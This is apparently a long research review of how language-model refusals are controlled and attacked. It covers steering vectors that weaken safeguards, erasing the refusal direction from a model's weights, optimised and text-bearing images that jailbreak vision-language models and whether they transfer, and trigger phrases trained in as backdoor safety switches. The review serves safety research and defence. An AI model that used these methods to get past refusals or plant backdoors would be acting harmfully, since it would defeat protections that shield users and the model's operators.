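Anyone who can set a threshold control can, almost by definition, also reverse it, because making a model stricter and making it looser are the same adjustment with opposite signs. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of control for a decision other than refusal, whether a model should act at all, for instance by calling a software tool. Adding a direction to the activations of five models made all five more likely to act, though one shift was no larger than random directions produced and another did not hold up when rechecked. On tests with a fixed answer word, adding a single number to that word's score generally worked as well as adding the direction.

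To raise separation, Dong and colleagues had to train the models on correct answers. This improved accuracy on new questions of the same kind by 17 to 24 points, but the gain did not carry over to other tests. Magic Image generalised somewhat better, since over-refusal also fell on sets of harmless requests not used in its optimisation.

A gain in separation can't be reversed as simply as a shift in the threshold. Removing Magic Image returns the model to its default, and a user who uploads a copy of the image gets a model that refuses more jailbreaks. An operator could probably publish such an image without giving anyone a way to loosen the model. The same isn't true of the images Xia and colleagues propose for operators with permissive rules. If one of those images works by loosening the threshold, a user might be able to take it from a permissive service and upload it to a strict one that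 runs the same model.

But an outsider with the model's weights can optimise a new image to try to worsen separation, by swapping the targets in both parts of the loss. Neither Xia and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried this. Balakrishnan and Phute's steering images raised and lowered a single refusal score, which cannot show whether separation changed.

Some evidence suggests that images can reduce separation. In Pixtral-12B, the blank image roughly halved refusals of harmful requests but barely changed refusals of harmless ones, which went from 3.6% to 4.2%. Separation fell from 1.76 to about 1.0, although nobody had optimised the image to reduce it. Attacks may also interfere with a model's recognition of harm. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction before the model starts to reply.

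An attacker could also raise the refusal threshold without changing separation. Rearranging the two formulas gives z(H) = d'/2 − c, so a high enough threshold cancels the effect of any gain in separation on refusals of harmful requests. On LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral with Magic Image still attached, an input that raised c by 0.73 would bring jailbreak refusals back down to 36.7%, the rate without any image, assuming separation stayed at 2.07. The model would then refuse fewer than 1% of harmless requests, so ordinary users would have no reason to complain. In three of Zhang and colleagues' settings, a blank image raised c by more than 0.73. Those settings used other models, and a blank image did not raise c on this one, but an attacker who optimises an image has a much stronger tool.

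## Steering vectors and their unintended effects on safety

An operator that runs a model on its own machines can change the model's refusals without an image, by adding a steering vector to the activations while the model generates a reply. Outsiders have no obvious way to do this on a hosted service, so the channel looks safer than an image. But in several studies from 2026, vectors made for other purposes weakened a model's safeguards.

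### How a steering vector works

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced a method that many later studies use. It starts from multiple-choice questions about some behaviour, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each question goes through the model twice, once followed by the letter of the sycophantic answer and once by the letter of the other answer. The software records the activations at that letter, in one layer of the model, and subtracts the second set from the first. The question is the same both times, so most of what the activations encode about it cancels out. Averaging over hundreds of questions gives the vector:

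v = average of [h(question, sycophantic answer) − h(question, other answer)]

The software then adds a multiple of v to the activations in the same layer whenever the model writes a reply:

new h = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. When a user proposed eating only dessert for every meal, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea with α = 2 and warned about sugar, calories and fat with α = −2. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU. Large values of α made the text worse.

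Panickssery and colleagues also made a vector for refusal. Across 50 test questions, Llama 2 13B gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78. Adding the vector raised this to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.56. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out that this vector worked on multiple-choice answers but not on refusals in full written replies, and they found one that worked on full replies.

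### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. At many points in each model, they subtracted the average activations on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. For each model, they kept the resulting vector that best controlled refusals and called it the refusal direction.

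Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Erasing the direction led models that had refused nearly all harmful requests to start answering them. Erasing removes however much of the direction each activation contains, while subtracting removes a fixed amount.

Arditi and colleagues say the refusal direction may represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, and that their results might not hold for proprietary models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work that found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a distinct direction for each, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal,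 as a threshold control would. The original method is still in use, and in November 2026 *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* applied a close variant to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Who can use the channel

Users of a hosted assistant can send text and perhaps images, but only whoever runs the system can supply steering vectors, so the third premise fails. A company that rents a closed model cannot supply them either, unless the provider adds a setting for it.

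Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has an operator's control over it. Arditi and colleagues also made the erasure permanent by editing a model's weights. This cost less than $5 in computing for a 70-billion-parameter model, and general abilities mostly survived. A system prompt gives little protection, because anyone running the model can leave it out. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of harmful test requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

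Outsiders can also change the same activations indirectly, even if only the operator can use the steering vector. Arditi and colleagues examined a computer-optimised string of text that makes Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests. With the string attached, activation along the refusal direction was about as weak as on harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it strong. They tested only one string on one model, but images that imitate steering vectors have a similar effect.

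Operators who take steering vectors or example texts from strangers face a further risk. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) showed that tampered examples can produce a vector that does its advertised job but also weakens the model's refusals. One defence undid about 82% of the damage.

### Vectors for unrelated traits

Even a steering vector made without malicious intent can affect refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested nine vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy, self-awareness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. None was meant to affect refusals. The study applied them to six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and sent 100 harmful requests, either plain or inside one of two simple jailbreak templates. Depending on the vector, attack success (the share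 of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer) rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50.

The main example is Qwen 14B. Without steering, it gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests. Steering it towards self-awareness raised the rate to 42%, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80%.

The 42% figure is probably not typical. Li and colleagues say that steering without a jailbreak usually changed attack success by less than 15 points. Two of them later steered the same model at the same maximum strength towards three traits, including self-awareness, and attack success on plain requests rose by an average of only 5.2 points. They used a different judge to assess the replies, which may explain part of the gap. The large effects under jailbreaks appear in both studies.

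A trait's ordinary meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it affected attacks. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks easier, as one might expect, but steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder. Li and colleagues got better predictions by measuring the cosine similarity between each vector and the model's refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Vectors pointing partly against the refusal direction made attacks more successful. Under one of the templates, cosine similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in attack success between vectors in five of the six models. This relationship is strong, but it rests on nine vectors per model. In the smallest model, it was absent under that template and present in the other two conditions.

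To find out whether the overlap causes the damage, Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction and repeated the tests. The average shift in attack success shrank by about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. So the overlap predicts well which vectors will weaken a model, but it accounts for only a modest part of the weakening. They suggest that refusal also depends on other directions, and that later layers may rebuild the removed part.

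The vectors also changed how often models refused harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the self-awareness vector reduced these false refusals and the anti-LGBTQ vector sharply increased them. Since refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose and fell together, at least part of the effect looks like a shift in the models' overall threshold for refusing.

### Vectors made from harmless data

The traits Li and colleagues tested were odd choices for a commercial product. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) made vectors for two purposes that a company might have. They made the first to stop a model refusing harmless requests, using 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply. They made the second to get the model to answer in JSON, a data format that other software can read, using 400 instructions with and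 without a request for that format. Neither set of examples contained anything harmful.

The attackers in this study could only send prompts and read replies. They could not see the vector or change it.

Both vectors had their intended effects. On Gemma-7B, the first cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised valid JSON output from 69% to 81%. But both also made some models less safe. When tested on 400 plainly harmful requests, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 2% without the first vector and 38.5% with it, while its refusals of harmless requests fell from 2% to zero. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers from zero to 11.5%.

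Steering also made jailbreaks more successful. One automated attack, which keeps rewriting a request until the model complies, succeeded 77% of the time against the original Llama-2-7B, 95% with the first vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector. With the first vector, the success rates of two other automated attacks rose from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%, in tests of only 50 requests each.

Xiong and colleagues made the first vector by computing a direction for refusal and reversing its sign. The operator was asking for less refusal, so getting it on harmful requests too is less surprising than the word "benign" implies. The JSON vector is better evidence of an unintended effect on safety, because formatting has no obvious connection to safety.

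Xiong and colleagues think the damage happens in the first few words of the reply. A model that starts with an apology tends to refuse, while one that starts with an opening bracket or "Sure" tends to answer. Consistent with this, steering changed the model's word probabilities most at the start of the reply. In their two-dimensional plots of the activations, about 60% of harmful requests landed among the harmless ones under either vector, but they treat such plots only as illustrations.

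A simple repair is to replace half the examples with harmful requests paired with refusals. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced harmful answers to plain requests from 36% to 5%, close to the unsteered model's 4% in that test. It also reduced the automated attack's success rate from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. The operator lost almost nothing, since the model still refused only 1% of harmless requests.

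Testing a steered model with plainly harmful requests would have caught the problem on Llama-3-8B, but such tests won't always be enough. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five steering methods to reduce over-refusal in models with up to 8 billion weights. The steered models kept their general abilities and largely continued to refuse plainly harmful requests, yet they became substantially easier to jailbreak, even with vectors built specifically to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

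### Removing the unsafe part

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) returned to the problem they and their colleagues had described in March. They used optimisation to search for the single direction responsible for weakening refusals, instead of removing the known refusal direction from the vector. They aimed to restore the unsteered model's refusals while keeping the vector's intended effect and without making the model refuse harmless requests more often.

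They tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) on three models. The table gives average attack success across the three traits and seven conditions (plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak).

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
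| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of the safety damage on Llama and left the Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The repair also worked against three jailbreak methods that the search had not used. On average, the repaired vectors kept 88% of their intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly exceeded their original effect on the other two models. Most of the harm a steering vector does to safety therefore seems avoidable, at least for these traits and models of this size.

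This result calls for some caution. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refuses only about 1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so a small threshold shift would hardly show there. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits on the search in a test on Llama, false refusals rose by about 50 points. The jailbreaks were general-purpose, not attacks designed around the repair.

Each vector also needs its own repair, which takes an hour and a half to two hours on one GPU. Li and Kasneci tried a shortcut on Qwen2.5-7B: they averaged the directions they had learned for the three traits and removed the average from a sycophancy vector. The original vector raised attack success by 10.6 points. Removing the average reduced that increase to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned for that vector brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

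### Reversing a vector, on purpose or by accident

Anyone who has a steering vector can reverse it by changing the sign of α. When Li and colleagues did this with their nine vectors, the effects roughly reversed, so vectors that had made attacks easier now made them harder.

The sign of a steering vector doesn't always predict its effect. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that point towards text showing a trait but consistently suppress that trait when added. On Llama-3.1-8B, Li and Kasneci found that steering in either direction could weaken safety. At full strength, the success of one automated attack rose by 29.9 points with a positive α and 23.6 points with a negative one. An operator therefore cannot assume that the opposite of a dangerous vector is safe. These exceptions don't stop someone who wants to weaken the model's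 safety, because they can try both signs and keep the one that works.

The first premise therefore holds for steering vectors. On a hosted service the other two can fail, in which case only the operator should be able to use the control. But the operator can weaken the safeguards unintentionally, and outsiders then benefit by sending ordinary prompts, even if they have no access to the channel and don't know it exists.

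The operator has to attack the model with and without a steering vector to find out how much easier the vector has made attacks. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing before release and again whenever the vector, its strength or the layers it acts on change.

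## Whether image jailbreaks work on models the attacker cannot inspect

Outsiders cannot supply steering vectors to a hosted service, but they can often upload pictures. If the service runs an open-weight model, outsiders can optimise a picture on the same weights, so the second premise, that they can find an input that works, is hard to dispute. If the model is closed, that premise depends on whether a picture optimised on another model also works on this one.

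Like an attacker, an operator that rents a closed model cannot inspect it, so any steering image the operator makes would have to transfer from another model. If images never transferred, only the company that trained the model could make one that worked.

### A large study that found almost no transfer

In 2023, two groups showed that optimised images could control vision-language models whose weights they had. Qi and colleagues made a single image that jailbroke a model on many different requests, and Bailey and colleagues made images that controlled a model's output in other ways. Neither group showed a jailbreak image working on other models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* that Qi's images made other models' replies more toxic without fully jailbreaking them, and that Bailey's group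 tried optimising images on two models together, but the images did not transfer.

There were reasons to expect image jailbreaks to work on models the attacker cannot inspect. Text strings optimised on open models had jailbroken GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, and altered pictures that fool one image classifier often fool another. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 new ones they released with the study.

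They optimised each image to make a model give useful answers to harmful requests, and measured success by cross-entropy, the loss that the optimisation lowers. They also asked Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and how helpful each reply was, because a reply can be offensive without helping anyone do damage.

The first attacks targeted 30 models, one at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. No image worked on any other model, even when the two models shared a language model or an image encoder, the component that first processes the picture.

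Next, they optimised images jointly on each of three different groups of eight models, an approach that had helped attacks transfer in earlier research. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests not used in the optimisation, but failed on every model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transferred only partially, and only between nearly identical models. Four models had the same components and random starting values, and differed only in how much extra training data they received. An image made for one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. In another test, an image made for a model after one pass through its training data became less effective on later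 versions of that model. After three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

Another pair of near-identical models showed no transfer. They differed only in whether the connector, a small network that passes information from the image encoder to the language model, had first been trained alone. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a strong sign that transfer depends on the connector. When they optimised an image on eight close relatives of a target model, it worked almost as well as it could on the target, except when the target was the model whose connector had been trained differently.

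These exceptions matter to an operator that fine-tunes an open-weight model and keeps the result private. Outsiders have the original model and can train more variants of it, so hiding the final weights may not protect the operator much. The operator's own steering image may also stop working when the model is updated, so the operator should retest it each time.

Schaeffer and colleagues allow that transferable image jailbreaks may exist. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and most of the models they tested came from one research family, Prismatic.

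### Why images might transfer worse than text

One explanation they consider is that an image gives the optimisation too much freedom. A text attack might consist of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of up to 160,000, so the number of possible strings has about 105 digits. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. With that much choice, the optimisation can find an image that exploits peculiarities of one model, or of eight, without exploiting any weakness that other models share. If so, restricting the image should improve transfer more than adding models does.

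Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a different explanation, based on the distinction between changing a model's input and changing its internal activations. Models trained on similar data tend to respond to an input in similar ways, but they may represent it differently inside. Their simplest example is a pair of models that always give the same output:

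first model: f(x) = w · φ(x)

second model: f(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

Here x is the input, φ(x) the activations, w the weights that turn activations into an output, and Q a rotation. The rotations cancel, so any change to the input affects both models equally. If an attacker instead adds δ to the activations, the output changes by w · δ in the first model and by w · Qδ in the second. When Q is random, the change in the second model is as likely to go the wrong way as the right way. Even if δ is the most effective choice for the first model, the average size of its effect on the second, as a fraction of its effect on the first, is only about

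√(2 / πH)

where H is the number of activations. With 4,096 of them, a common number in models with 7 billion weights, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like a change to the activations. The connector inserts the image's information directly into the language model, and each model's connector does this differently. When the researchers compared how different models represented the same images just after the connector, no two models represented them similarly.

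Gupta and colleagues optimised text attacks, which do not pass through the connector, on pairs of Prismatic models and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from zero to 100%, so these models do share weaknesses, even though Schaeffer's images failed to exploit them. Attacks also transferred when the researchers left out the connector and directly optimised the numbers it would normally produce. A user of a hosted service could not do this, because they can upload a picture but cannot supply those numbers.

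In another test, attacks on activations transferred well between 13 versions of one Llama language model, fine-tuned on three different datasets. The versions had very similar activations. This is another reason for an operator not to rely on private fine-tuning.

The explanation may not cover every model. Real models differ by more than a rotation. Gupta and colleagues also tested only models with a connector, while some models process images and text together from the start. Rando and colleagues (2024) found no transfer between those models either. Gupta and colleagues mention a hypothesis that larger models have more similar internal representations, which would make transfer easier over time as models grow.

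### Later reports of transfer

*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single image can jailbreak a model it was not made for. The researchers optimised images on three of four open models at a time and tested them on the fourth. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply. Most entries are ranges because the researchers made several images.

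| Model tested | No attack | Image made on the other three models | Image made on a group including this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 2.1–2.3% | 32.0–83.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 2.9% | 5.0% | 45.0–81.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.4% | 2.1–2.6% | 24.3–53.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5% | 31.4–32.2% | 68.9–95.6% |

Only LLaVA-1.5 shows clear transfer, and it was already the least safe of the four models. The no-attack figures come from requests without a picture, and a blank white image alone halves refusals of harmful requests in one version of LLaVA-1.5. Some or all of the rise could therefore come from attaching any picture. On the other three, the results look much like Schaeffer's.

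Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They optimised one image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on five other open models, two from the same Qwen family but trained separately and three from other families. On about 500 harmful instructions, the attack succeeded 52.2% of the time on average, compared with 6% for the plain instructions.

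The attack also adds wording to each request, which could cause part of the effect. Cui and colleagues checked this on four of the five models by leaving out the image.

| Model | No attack | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

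On LLaVA-v1.6 the text accounts for nearly all of the attack's success, but on the other three models the image adds between 28 and 62 points. Cui and colleagues did not test a blank image, but they did test images made with two older methods, and with those all three models answered fewer than 5% of the requests. The gain therefore probably doesn't come from attaching just any picture, although the older attacks used different wording.

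One of the older methods succeeded on 70% of requests to the model it was optimised on but only 5.2% of requests to the other models, which agrees with Schaeffer's finding. The new method restricts what the optimised image can look like, and its results also support the idea that such images usually have too much freedom. Without the restrictions, the image still succeeded 63.3% of the time on its source model, but only 2.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9.4% on GLM-4.1V.

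Results on commercial models were weaker. Success rose from 26% to 38.8% on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. These are small models, and Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 50 requests per model, which would mean the attack produced only five to seven more answers per model. There is no text-only result for these models, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the image.

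Cui and colleagues found that attacks between open models generally transferred better from larger models and to smaller ones. A large commercial model may therefore be harder to attack than these three, but attackers will also have larger open models on which to develop attacks.

Success also varies widely between targets. In one test in *FORCE* (2025), images made on a single open model worked 66% of the time on Idefics3 and 50% on LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, but only 7% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. High rates on a weakly protected model are little evidence of transfer, because the model may comply without an attack. In one of Cui's tests, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral answered 80% of harmful requests with no attack.

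### Recent results on commercial models

In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates. They optimised images on Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them on models from other developers. On the open models InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the attack succeeded 70% and 78.6% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same requests as plain text. On the commercial models GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it succeeded 41.9% and 47.1% of the time.

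These attackers had more information about the target than Schaeffer's did. The method assumes that they have already sent the target a collection of images and recorded its responses, which then guide the optimisation. Leaving out part of that guidance cut the success rate on the two open targets by 15 to 31 points. To attack a commercial service, an attacker would first have to send it those images, which would give the provider a chance to notice.

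The images in the commercial tests were also made for particular requests. A steering image has to work across many requests, which is harder. Zhang, Hu and colleagues made one general-purpose image and tried it on 40 new requests. It worked on 34 with the source model and on 22 with InternVL3.5, but they tested it only on open models.

They give no success rate for GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro without an attack, so it is unclear how much the images added. The requests cover subjects such as legal and financial advice, where a judge might count an ordinary helpful answer as a violation. On GPT-5.6, the attack succeeded 59.8% of the time for financial advice and 20.6% for illegal activity. Cui and colleagues put requests from the same benchmark to five open models without any attack and, using a different judge, counted 35% of the replies as successes.

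Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the optimised images with FigStep, an older attack that puts the harmful request in the picture as readable text. FigStep succeeded 17.3% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 19.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the optimised images did better in all 13 subject areas. The optimised images therefore probably had a substantial effect, even if accounting for the missing baseline would reduce it.

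An operator of a closed model should therefore not rely on Schaeffer's result as protection. The result still holds when an attacker optimises an image in the standard way and tries it on an unrelated model, but attackers now have better methods, including some that use the target's replies to refine the attack.

### Images that change what a model sees

Optimised pixels transfer to other models much more reliably when the aim is to make a model misread the picture. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs to make models describe a different scene. They optimised the changes on public image encoders, without sending anything to the target models. The attack counted as successful if a model's description of the altered photograph was close enough to its description of the scene the attackers had chosen. Across 10 commercial models, it succeeded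 77.1% of the time on average, with rates of 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6.

Nie and colleagues did not test whether their images made a model answer harmful text requests, so their result doesn't show that steering images transfer. Models from different developers learn to recognise many of the same objects, which gives this kind of attack a common target. Pictures affect the models' refusals less consistently, as the tests with a blank image showed.

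The result matters to operators that use a model to screen uploaded pictures. When Nie and colleagues altered violent, sexual and other unsafe images, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 65.7% to 1%. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help. In a separate test on GPT-5.5, the scene-changing attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning.

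### Steering images on unseen models

Balakrishnan and Phute ran the tests closest to an operator's situation. They tried their joint loosening and tightening images, made on LLaVA-1.5 and IDEFICS2, on seven other models. The table gives each model's refusal score, from 0 to 1, with a random image for comparison.

| Unseen model | Random image | Loosening image | Tightening image |
|---|---|---|---|
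| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.879 | 0.852 | 0.870 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.478 | 0.430 | 0.478 |
| LLaVA-Llama-3-8B | 0.596 | 0.569 | 0.588 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.866 | 0.859 | 0.870 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.609 | 0.609 | 0.594 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.464 | 0.457 | 0.486 |
| GPT-4V | 0.504 | 0.478 | 0.522 |

The loosening image lowered the score on six models and left Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score unchanged. The largest drop was 0.048, compared with drops of 0.23 and 0.29 on the two models the image was made for. The tightening image raised the score on three models, by at most 0.022, and lowered it on three others.

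These results suggest that loosening transfers more easily than tightening, but the effects are too small to establish it. If true, it would be the worst outcome for operators, because outsiders could transfer an attack to a closed model while operators could not transfer a defence.

For the commercial models, the score is the share of test questions the model refused to answer. The test has so few questions that one changed answer moves the score by about 0.007, and GPT-4 Turbo's drop with the loosening image equals one answer. Another loosening image, made on LLaVA-1.5 alone, raised GPT-4V's score by 0.036 when it was meant to lower it. That change is larger than the one the joint image produced on GPT-4V.

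The apparent difference in strength between loosening and tightening also depends on the random image used as the baseline. Averaged over the seven models, the loosening image changed the score by −0.020 and the tightening image by +0.002. If the random image produced scores 0.009 higher than a neutral image would, the corrected changes would be about −0.011 and +0.011, which are equal in size. Two of the models also started near 0.87, so their scores had less room to rise than to fall.

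Comparing the two steering images avoids the problem with the random image. The tightening image gave a higher score than the loosening image on six of the seven models, and the average difference across all seven was 0.022. If either image were equally likely to score higher on each model, the tightening image would score higher on at least six of the seven about 6% of the time. Some of the intended effect may therefore transfer, but this comparison cannot show whether it comes from the loosening image, the tightening image or both.

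Optimising an image on two models may have helped a little. On five of the seven unseen models, the loosening image made on both models gave a lower score than either loosening image made on a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues saw no such benefit with groups of eight models, unless those models were closely related to the target. Balakrishnan and Phute suggest that larger groups could lead to fully transferable steering images, but they did not test this.

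For now, an operator that rents a closed model would gain almost nothing from an image like these, and an outsider who used the loosening image on the same model would gain very little.

### Images that carry a readable request

Some harmful images work by communicating a request, so they don't need to transfer from one model to another. Anyone can make one without a model's weights, and any model that understands the picture will receive the request. FigStep's pictures of text are one example. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) tested others on six leading models, including pictures that conveyed a harmful request through symbols, substituted objects or visual puzzles. On Claude Haiku 4.5, requests encoded in visual symbols succeeded 40.9% of the time, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent code in text. Azulay and colleagues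 conclude that safety training on text does not automatically extend to harmful requests in pictures.

Readable pictures can be about as effective as optimised ones. In one test by Cui and colleagues, FigStep succeeded 66.5% of the time on average across five open models, compared with 71.1% for their optimised image and 40.6% without an attack. FigStep did better than the optimised image on two of the five models. But an attacker using FigStep needs a new picture for every request, while one optimised image can be reused for all of them.

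A readable picture presents one request in a form the model handles badly, without changing the model's general readiness to refuse. Any operator that accepts pictures takes on this risk. Software can extract text from a picture and check it like a typed message, but this would not stop an optimised image that contains no words. It would also miss some of Azulay's pictures, which use harmless words or objects to stand in for harmful ones.

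The two kinds of image can overlap. When Cui and colleagues restricted their optimisation to make it transfer better, shapes resembling letters began to appear in the image. They think these shapes work across models because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures. If they are right, making optimised images look more like text may help them transfer better.

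## Trigger phrases trained into a model as safety switches

A trigger works only because someone trained it into the model, unlike optimised images and readable pictures, which exploit weaknesses the model already has. Security researchers have long studied such backdoors as attacks, and since 2024 several groups have proposed them as safety controls. Some proposed triggers make a model stricter, while others make it more permissive.

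### How training ties a behaviour to a phrase

An operator who wants a made-up word to switch on refusals needs two sets of examples. One pairs requests with the model's usual answers. The other puts the word in front of similar requests and pairs them with refusals. The operator then fine-tunes the model on both sets, adjusting its weights to lower a combined loss:

total loss = loss on examples without the trigger + λ × loss on examples with the trigger

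The number λ is the weight given to the second set. The two sets contain similar requests, so only the made-up word reliably shows which kind of reply should follow. Training can lower both losses together only by making the reply depend on the word. With the second set alone, the model could learn to refuse everything.

The same calculation works with the behaviours swapped. If the training examples with the trigger word contain answers to harmful requests and the others contain refusals, the word switches refusals off.

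### A secret prompt that protects a fine-tuned model

The use of trigger phrases for safety began with a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, and the company trains and runs the model. A customer who uploads even a few harmful examples can remove most of the model's refusals. The company can add its own safety examples, which pair harmful questions with refusals, but it may need a lot of them.

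*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents BackdoorAlign, a method for making a few safety examples more effective. It puts a secret prompt of 150 random tokens in front of each safety example, and the company later puts the same prompt in front of every request it sends to the model. The customer's harmful examples lack the prompt, so they provide the contrast needed for training and may strengthen the link between the prompt and refusing.

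Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 harmful examples, with and without 11 safety examples. The table shows the share of 275 harmful questions that the models did not refuse.

| Model | Original model | No defence | Plain safety examples | Safety examples with secret prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.3% | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.5% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |

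The researchers counted refusals by searching for set phrases, so a harmless but evasive reply could count as a successful attack. But harmfulness scores from GPT-4 ranked the defences in the same order.

The method also helped when harmful examples made up a small part of a customer's data. After training on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 failed to refuse 72% of harmful questions without a defence, 22.5% with plain safety examples and 10.5% with the secret prompt. It still learned to summarise almost as well.

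To check that the training gave the prompt its effect, Wang and colleagues ran two versions of Llama-2 with and without the prompt.

| Safety examples used in training | Prompt attached | Prompt left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| With the secret prompt | 3.6% | 26.2% |

The prompt had almost no effect on the model trained without it. The model trained with it became much less safe when the prompt was missing, but still refused somewhat more harmful questions than the model trained on plain examples. Some of the safety training therefore carried over to requests without the trigger.

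Wang and colleagues want this prompt kept secret because a customer who knew it could use it in the fine-tuning data to break its link with refusals. An outsider who sent it to the model would only make the model stricter. Random tokens are hard to guess, and they also worked better than a readable safety instruction of similar length. With the readable instruction, the model failed to refuse 7.3% of harmful questions. The researchers suggest that a model may learn an unusual string more easily as a trigger.

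Attaching the prompt did not reduce the fine-tuned models' general abilities much, if at all. But the tests used exam questions and ordinary conversation, so they do not show whether the models became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound risky.

### Triggers for several purposes

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li and colleagues describe useful backdoors with three parts: a trigger T, an activation mechanism A and a utility function U. For a request x,

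reply = U(x) if A(T, x) = 1, and f(x) otherwise

Here f is the model's usual behaviour, U is the behaviour the operator wants the trigger to produce, and A equals 1 when the trigger is present.

The experiments covered triggers for four tasks: refusing harmful requests, answering in a set style, stating who configured the model, and unlocking medical answers. Each task used 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without. The four models had 7 to 13 billion weights, and training took about two to four minutes per task.

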